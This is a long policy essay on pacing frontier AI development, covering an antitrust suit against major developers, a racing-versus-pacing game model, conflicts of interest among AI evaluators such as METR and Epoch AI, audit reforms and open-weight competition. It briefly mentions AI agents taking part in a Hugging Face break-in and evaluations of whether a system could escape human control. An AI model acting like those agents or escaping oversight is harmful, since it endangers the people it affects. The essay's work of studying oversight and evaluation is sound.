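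Common standards need care because companies can use them to shut out competitors. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote, and the proposal failed by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust case over this to stand. The steel makers had argued that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes. That may have been a good argument, but companies competing with plastic conduit were the wrong people to decide it.

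### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, that the coordination began with the employees' statement in July, and that subscribers will get less for their money.

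The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. CBS News quotes the complaint's central line, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is the same principle on which the engineers lost in 1978.

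The plaintiffs will have trouble proving that there was an agreement. Praising a rival's essay does not create a contract, and Altman's promise to admit evaluators does not restrict any company's output. The employees who signed in July were asking for government action, and the Constitution generally protects competitors who lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their customers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to such requests. But companies seldom write their agreements down, and courts sometimes infer one from public signals followed by parallel conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone.

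The companies' conduct since September does not help the plaintiffs much. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Subscribers would also have to estimate the monetary value of improvements they never received. Even a weak case can matter, though, if the companies' lawyers respond by forbidding staff to talk to their counterparts at other developers. That could hinder the exchange of warnings as well as discussions about the pace of development.

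### The cartel objection

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit established developers, whatever Amodei's intentions, because new companies could not bear the regulatory burden. Il Foglio applies the idea of raising rivals' costs to the embedded evaluators, arguing that a restriction Anthropic accepts alone becomes an advantage only once the state imposes it on everyone else. In Washington, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies doubted the proposed antitrust waiver for similar reasons, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

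Amodei had answered a version of this charge before he made the proposal. In an August argument with the investor David Sacks, who accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI" (a licensing office like those for American drivers), he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Fortune (2026) reports his point that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies below a certain size. The thresholds in California and New York support his point. His November plan also applies only to frontier companies.

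But this reply does not answer the cartel objection, because even if small companies are exempt, a cartel can profit by ending an expensive contest among its own members. Suppose two developers each spend $40 billion a year on training, mostly to avoid falling behind the other. If both halve their spending, they stay level, keep their customers and save $20 billion a year each, while customers get worse models than they would have had.

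Whether such a deal deserves to be called a cartel depends on what the developers do with the $20 billion. They would profit from the delay if they kept the money, but if they moved it into safety research, their profits would not rise and the public would get something in return for the delay. Antitrust lawyers and safety researchers should both want to know how much computing power each company used for training, for customers and for safety before and after it slowed down.

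Sacks's alternative, which ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses, is to rely on product liability, so that developers pay for the harm they do. This gives competitors no reason to meet. It would also fit the race models in which private liability corrects the incentive to rush. But a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its own value, and the victims of a rogue agent may struggle to prove whose agent it was. Amodei wrote in November that the law needs both liability and safety statutes. Unusually for an industry executive, he volunteered that complying with a safety statute should not protect a company from being sued.

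Other critics find pacing far too weak. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks how Amodei would find out that it was impossible.

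### Slowing down without an agreement

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in response to this debate. They ask whether two firms that care only about profit might slow down without a contract or a government forcing them to. If so, much of the antitrust problem would disappear.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate of disaster can grow with the distance above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate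 β with its rival's.

Take two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both keep pace with it forever, each firm's future is worth this multiple of its current annual profit, where r is the rate at which it discounts the future:

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race forever, and the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ, the multiple is

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

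Racing makes profits grow faster but may end them. With illustrative values of α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, pacing is worth 5 years of current profit, and the value of racing depends on the danger.

| Rate of disaster above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 6.7 | 5 | Race |
| 15% a year | 4 | 5 | Either |
| 30% a year | 2.5 | 5 | Pace |

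The boundary between racing and "either" is (1 − g)(α − β), which here is 10 per cent a year. Below it, the firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they have no reason to slow down.

When racing carries an annual rate of disaster above 10 per cent, both firms would be better off pacing, but each needs to know what the other will do. If a rival is going to race regardless, a firm that slows down loses customers without reducing the danger, because the rival alone pushes the frontier above the threshold. Two firms can therefore race at a 15 per cent annual rate of disaster, with a 53 per cent chance of ruin within five years, although both would earn more by pacing. If each expects the other to pace, neither gains by breaking away, because the rival would race to catch up, the lead would vanish, and both would end up racing, which is worth 4, instead of pacing, which is worth 5.

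If the rate of disaster is constant, the upper boundary is (1 − g)α, or 25 per cent here. Beyond it, a firm that is ahead would rather wait for its rival than keep racing, because the leader's own speed determines the danger. A permanent race is then no longer a stable outcome. Faster safety research, more patient firms and greater danger all favour pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

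None of this requires the firms to speak to each other, and antitrust law does not forbid a company to slow down because it fears setting off a race. Altman's view that OpenAI could start without an exemption fits the model. A waiver would help most in the middle of the table, where the firms could settle on either outcome and talking might determine which. At 5 per cent a waiver would achieve little, since each firm would go back to racing unless somebody enforced the deal. A public essay by one chief executive, followed within hours by the approval of three others, partly serves the same purpose as a private conversation, and that may be why the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed it.

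### More rivals and hidden progress

The model assumes that two firms agree on how dangerous the race is, but real developers disagree, and one optimist can be enough to start a race. A firm that believes the rate of disaster is 5 per cent races, and once it has passed the others, they gain little by staying behind. Suppose each firm independently has a 10 per cent chance of being that optimistic. The chance that at least one is an optimist is then 19 per cent with two firms and 41 per cent with five.

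An optimistic developer does less harm if it is far behind, because the level of danger depends only on the leader. If the leaders slow to half speed and a follower six months behind keeps racing, the follower needs a year to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore gain useful time by slowing down on their own. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the two companies dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. But the follower in this example still catches up after a year, so a plan that depends on two companies must also address a third that keeps racing.

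Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead before anyone responds. In one version of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden and bring neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them. With the illustrative numbers and a 15 per cent rate of disaster, a firm gains from racing secretly only if it can hide it for about 22 months. At an 11 per cent rate, four months is enough. Companies that see only a moderate danger would need very good information about one another to trust a pacing agreement, and they would have little reason to provide it.

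Even well-informed companies might not know what to look for. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI models, argued that nobody can measure the frontier. Developers also can't see where the safety threshold is, although the theoretical model treats it as common knowledge. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the proposal, were running on a research model OpenAI had not released. The assumption that hidden models are harmless was therefore wrong in that case, and an agreement covering only public launches would not have applied to that model.

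### What the proposer gives up

A company seeking power would be expected to propose a slowdown when it is ahead, because a limit then helps preserve its position. The same is true of a company seeking victory if the limit binds whoever is behind it. A company concerned for the public would be expected to propose one when the danger grows, even if it is losing. Amodei's timing does not show which motive applies. In 2023, when he thought a pause made little sense, the models were weak, but Anthropic was also well behind OpenAI. By September 2026 the models were dangerous, and Anthropic was a leader less than ten weeks from selling its shares. Musk's motive is also unclear, because a company that is behind has an interest in the leaders slowing down, and his three words of support on social media did not oblige his own company to do anything.

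The terms of a proposed slowdown are better evidence of the proposer's motives than its timing. Suppose developer A has a capability of 10 and developer B has 8. If a rule lets each advance by 1 a year, A stays ahead for as long as the rule lasts. A rule that stops anyone from going beyond 10 until safety improves would let B catch up while A waits, so A would risk its lead by proposing it.

Amodei's November plan is closer to the second. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he rejected caps on computing power in favour of blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified public agency would set the thresholds, and regulators could stop a release, a training run or internal use. He also wanted a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors,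 except for safety work. The plan's effect depends almost entirely on the thresholds, but he gave no values for them. The plan would restrict Anthropic first if they were set just below the capabilities of its best model, but would restrict no company for a while if they were set just above.

Some of the plan would require little change from Amodei. Mowshowitz points out that the major developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test would change nothing unless a bad result has consequences. Other parts are more demanding. Amodei opposed broad preemption and wanted states to remain free to go further than a federal law, while the rest of the industry has lobbied mainly to prevent that.

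Anthropic has begun to apply a version of the plan to itself. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei denied that any incident had forced the delay. If a new model would add a tenth to revenue, as assumed earlier, a six-week delay would cost about $770 million. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before new models help build their successors, though this is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. He described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

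Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, which at the company's size is more than $100 billion. Other things may have moved the price, and shareholders can like a decision that is still a sacrifice for the company. Still, the gap between 14 days and 60 is the most useful figure in the plan. The usual excuse for the gap is that a company cannot wait alone while its rivals press on, and Amodei's proposed law would remove that excuse. Until such a law passes, Anthropic could lengthen its own wait a week at a time and publish what each week cost.

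## Who tests the developers, and who pays the testers

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan will be of little use if they have too much to lose by reporting bad news. AI evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see anything important, and they often rely on free computing power from the developer as well.

### What a tester needs from the company it tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgment and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their equipment. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to continue the work over time. A developer can interfere with any of these conditions without changing the findings themselves.

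A developer can influence a test most easily by controlling the tester's access. Someone using the public version of a chatbot cannot see how the model behaves without its safeguards, what went wrong during training or what the staff worried about. Developers have reportedly limited what evaluators see and given them very little time (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a developer does share internal information, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. That contract can affect the timing and scope of the test and what the tester may publish.

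Evaluators can also depend on developers for computing. Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text, and long tests of AI agents use a great many tokens. Many developers give evaluators free credits to cover them. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never became more than partly independent. A wealthy Californian non-profit can buy its own tokens, but it still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

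Testing organisations and developers also hire from the same small group of people, so a tester may have worked for the developer last year or may hope to work there next year. Any of these ties can influence a test even if nobody offers a bribe. An organisation that will need access to the developer's next model has a reason to be gentle about this one.

### METR's money and its rules

METR, the Berkeley non-profit that Amodei named as a suitable embedded evaluator, has tried harder than most to avoid taking developers' money. It relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations made or directed by frontier developers' employees. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026.

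METR's rule on gifts from developers' employees used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to such gifts if the employees were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, she gave this as an example of METR's "conflicting incentives".

METR still accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all supplied access and tokens. METR does not give the tokens' dollar value, so readers cannot compare it with the $71 million.

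Apollo Research, another evaluator, does charge its clients. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and says that Apollo accepts no payment that depends on the results. A market-rate fee is easy to see and to value, but it gives the evaluator a commercial reason to want the client back, an incentive METR avoids.

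METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which apply to its relationships with developers and its funding as well as to technical details. Such confidentiality is normal for an organisation that handles unreleased models, but it means that some of the facts an outsider would need to judge METR's independence may be confidential.

### Checking the charge against METR

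In September 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, responded to Amodei's essay by telling the industry to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A Townhall column by Erick Erickson quoted him and made further claims about Anthropic's investors. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column, so it needs checking against other evidence.

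Sacks was largely right about investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR's listed funding sources include recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's giving. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested in the same round, and METR also lists his philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences. The Townhall column wrongly says that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, led the round, though he did take part. METR doesn't name his main foundation, Coefficient Giving, as a supporter. But its list ends with "many others" and gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of METR's money comes from people with a stake in Anthropic.

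METR's ban on donations covers employees of frontier developers but not investors. An investor who owns 1 per cent of a developer may have far more to lose from a bad test result than an engineer who works there. However, Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to stop companies, including Anthropic, from building the systems they are racing to build. This suggests that he is not giving money to protect his shares.

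Sacks also had a point about staff, though the ties are older and less specific to Anthropic than he suggested. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano led, and became a separate organisation in 2023. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that relies on the New York Post, correctly describes Christiano as Amodei's former housemate and OpenAI colleague. In a 2017 notice about a grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) disclosed that the two men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who later rewrote Anthropic's safety framework. Christiano was also one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left in 2024, but he does not run METR.

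METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, and Barnes came from OpenAI and DeepMind. This history could make METR lenient toward the whole industry, but it gives it little reason to favour Anthropic over its rivals.

The Blaze also objects to METR's connections with Oxford University and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These connections are better evidence of a shared outlook than of leniency, since effective altruists who work on AI tend to be more frightened of it than most people. Kalkar and colleagues warn of a "monoculture" in which testers and developers hold similar views about which dangers matter. A METR evaluator might be strict about whether an AI system could escape human control but never think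 to ask how it treats job applicants.

Anthropic chose METR and gave it desks but does not pay it, although the Townhall column claims that Anthropic hired the evaluator. METR's general answer to doubts about its independence is that it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments of companies. Under the National Academies' definition, METR has a conflict of interest. The severity of that conflict depends partly on sums that METR has not published.

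### What METR has written about its hosts

METR's findings are better evidence about its independence than its friendships are. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak (METR, 2026). METR was more critical of Anthropic's case on AI that automates research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk.

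METR published its most consequential finding on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. After about 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI accounted for much of the speedup. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report "understates the level of acceleration". METR probably wouldn't have published this so close to the share sale if it mainly wanted to please Anthropic.

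The finding also bears on Anthropic's promises to delay, which can take effect once automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. METR's range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so Anthropic could reasonably disagree. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic itself decides whether METR's measurement triggers the promises.

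Anthropic also removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that explaining the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but only the second concerns safety, and readers who can't see the deleted passages can't tell which reason applied to each.

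METR has been unusually frank about how such relationships affect it. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of several developers, explains that METR's work depends on good relations with the companies. METR therefore offered participants a "silent exit" from the study and seldom contested their redactions, and it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. As a result, METR's published criticisms, though real, are an incomplete record of what its staff thought.

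### What a desk in the office adds

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how it builds its models. METR may say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

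These terms are much better than those most testers get. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR was the only one in the top tier when the company announced them. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may also publish without permission. The lowest tier, which includes the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's consent to publish the results.

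McCandlish said that the November study was separate from the embedded arrangement, but repeating it would be one way to judge the new terms. Anthropic's examples of permitted redactions do not include commercial sensitivity. The new terms will have made a real difference if METR's embedded staff repeat the study and can publish what is driving the speed-up, but little difference if Anthropic deletes the same passages on the grounds that they are details of how it builds its models.

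Embedded staff can also find things that nobody thought to ask about. Someone who reads internal messages every day may notice, for example, that a safety review has been rescheduled twice. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Continuing access also suits a product that changes quickly. Leading developers release a model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a report on one version soon goes out of date.

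Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". His firm works in the same field, but the difference in staffing supports his objection.

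In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that they had become too deferential to the banks, and people he interviewed described examiners adopting the views of the institutions where they worked. Those examiners had legal powers and a public salary, while METR's six have neither, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

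Even an independent team would have to take a lot on trust. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the first. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

### The benchmark OpenAI paid for

In an earlier case, a tester was late to disclose who was paying it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. On the same day Epoch revealed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

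OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had promised verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the results. Some of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing it until around the launch of o3, and he accepted that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors.

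When Epoch tested the public version of o3 the following April, it solved about 10 per cent. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with more computing power, and the problem set had changed. But a reader in December 2024 could not tell whether the result was impressive or contaminated. The secrecy did more damage than the funding, since somebody had to pay the mathematicians, and a developer that wants a hard test for its own models is a natural customer.

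Epoch AI now publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. Its *Support us* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. An OpenAI executive could therefore make the same complaint about Epoch that Sacks made about METR and, unlike Sacks, would know the date and amount of the funding.

### Evidence from bonds and chimneys

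The best-known warning about testers paid by those they test comes from finance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could try another. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given the top grade by the agency Moody's in 2006 were later downgraded.

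The agencies also made honest mistakes, such as assuming that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, so the crisis alone cannot show how much the payments affected their ratings. A change in who paid the agencies in the 1970s provides clearer evidence. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the grades the two gave to the same bonds. Moody's gave higher grades until Standard & Poor's also started to charge issuers, and then the difference disappeared.

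A developer that shops around for testers can mislead the public even if every tester is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and any competent tester has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. If an outside body assigns one tester, the chance of a clean result is 30 per cent. If the developer can commission three testers and publish whichever result it likes, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent.

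The strongest evidence for a remedy comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required polluting factories to hire private auditors every year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

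Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varies between plants), presumably because they expected honest readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

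The trial changed several things at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements are harder to copy in AI. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and show that the auditor lied, but two competent teams can test the same model for its ability to help someone make a weapon and disagree in good faith, because there is no accepted way to measure much of what they are testing.

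### Remedies and what they leave

The remedies for an evaluator's conflicts work on different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of money and ties | Secrecy about the conflict | The conflict |
| Recusal and bans on holding shares | A personal stake in the result | Donors' shares, and the need for access |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Hope of a quick move to the developer | Fewer people willing to be testers |
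| A levy with assigned auditors | Shopping for a lenient tester | The developer's control of access, unless the law compels it |
| Government testers | Dependence on the developer's money | The government's own interests |

AEF-1, a standard that Conrad Stosz and other evaluators published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. Under it, nobody should evaluate a company if they or an immediate relative directly hold its shares. This rule matters more since Anthropic's listing, because few people could previously buy shares in a frontier developer and now any tester with a brokerage account can. The rule covers individuals, so it would not affect an organisation whose donors own the shares. Two METR employees helped write the standard, so testers had a part in setting the rules for their own work.

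Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry in either direction. The cooling-off periods would make it harder for auditing organizations to hire. Barnes wrote that METR's growth depends on hiring excellent researchers, and that the salaries at AI companies make this hard. Researchers who must also promise not to join a developer for a year or two after leaving would have one more reason to take a job at a developer instead.

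Kalkar and colleagues would add a rule from accountancy that bars evaluators from selling advice to companies they evaluate. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing it and $27 million from other work for it. The rule would be awkward for Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture, which is setting up an evaluation practice and also does business with AI developers.

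Their main proposal goes further by requiring developers to pay a fee into a fund that neither developers nor evaluators control. Approved evaluators would submit plans for each job, and a committee would choose among them on competence, rotating the work when several qualified. The developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator as the work progressed, whatever the result. If the developer withheld information, an arbitrator could order it to cooperate, and the evaluator could report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so withholding information would no longer lead to a pass.

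Developers would hardly notice the cost. A levy of 0.2 per cent on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised $66 million, nearly as much as METR raised from all its donors in six months. The shortage of qualified evaluators is a more serious obstacle, because assigning evaluators at random does little when only one or two organisations can do the job. Politics is another obstacle. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board to assign credit rating agencies to new securities, but Congress reduced the plan to a study and the regulator never put the plan into practice. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations that such a fund might pay, so they have an interest in it too, although the evidence from Gujarat does not depend on them.

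Government testers would not need developers' money, or their permission if the law gave them the necessary powers. But governments have their own interests. The Trump administration has spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic while buying AI from Anthropic's competitors, so a federal laboratory's harsh verdict on Claude would raise suspicions of bias. Kalkar and colleagues also mention political shifts, uncertain budgets and caps on public salaries as problems for government testing. Britain has a partial compromise in which its AI Security Institute does its own testing and also helps fund METR.

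### Private regulators

Some proposals would give private testers part of the state's job. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

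Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposed making the arrangement voluntary and rewarding developers that met a licensed private body's standards with protection from some lawsuits over harm their models caused. If the body proved negligent, it would lose its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

Clark worked at OpenAI when he wrote the paper and co-founded Anthropic the following year. Ball later took a job at OpenAI. A later job is weak evidence of bias in earlier work, and both ideas should be judged on their merits. But both men now have a stake in how lawmakers fill in the details.

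The main weakness is that the developer still chooses its regulator. The credit rating agencies also had official recognition and competed for business from the companies they graded. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to notice when a private regulator is too lenient. That could work for frequent accidents, which produce statistics, but it would work badly for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, because a lax regulator and a strict one would have the same record until one occurred.

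In September 2026, California adopted SB 813, which lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" that show expertise, independence and documented methods. Verifiers have until 2028 to obtain the designation. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The laws may help customers identify qualified testers, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 813 does not require any developer to be evaluated.

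Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits, starting in 2028, by outside auditors who are financially independent of them. Who pays for the audits will depend on whether an audit fee counts as financial dependence. If it does, someone other than the developer will have to pay. Otherwise, the mandatory audits will follow the credit rating model, in which the company being assessed pays the assessor.

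### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

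The companies gave up little by promising to accept an outside auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to admit embedded evaluators, and listed companies are used to paying auditors. The accord still brought in firms that had promised less, notably Meta, which had refused to sign the European code that included rules on outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues object that the accord endorses the existing arrangement, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators, and that this could devalue independent verification.

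Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The clearest action by a signatory so far came eleven days later, when Anthropic let in six METR employees, fulfilling a promise Amodei had made before the accord existed.

Congress could give the promise legal force through the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. Unless lawmakers also decide who assigns the auditor and who can order the developer to open its files, a company could comply by choosing the licensed auditor it expects to be most lenient.

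## Safety arguments against open and Chinese rivals

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download, run and modify. After that, the developer no longer controls the model and cannot fix or withdraw every copy, even if an auditor tells it to. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for customers. When OpenAI and Anthropic warn lawmakers about these models, they are making a safety argument that also serves their commercial interests.

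### What a free model does to prices

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, whose weights they keep secret. Their prices have to cover training as well as the computing for each task. A hosting company can offer an open-weight model without having paid to train it, so hosts undercut one another until the price is little more than the cost of running the model. Suppose a task needs $4 of computing on either kind of model. A closed developer might charge $10 to recover its research spending, while a host could charge $5 and still make a profit. The closed developer can keep charging $10 only while its model does something the open one cannot.

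Open models also give customers more control. A bank can run one on its own machines without sending records to a supplier, and a hospital can train one further on its own documents. Neither loses access if the developer raises its prices or switches the model off, as Anthropic did when the June export restrictions arrived.

Closed developers have only a few months to charge more for each advance before open-weight rivals catch up. In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that the best closed American models were just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. That is a lead of roughly two models at one release every two months. Mozilla supports open models and had a reason to find a small gap. But Amodei, who has the opposite incentive, also thinks that Chinese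 developers can get within a few months of American ones by copying. The true gap may be somewhat larger. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer than they are.

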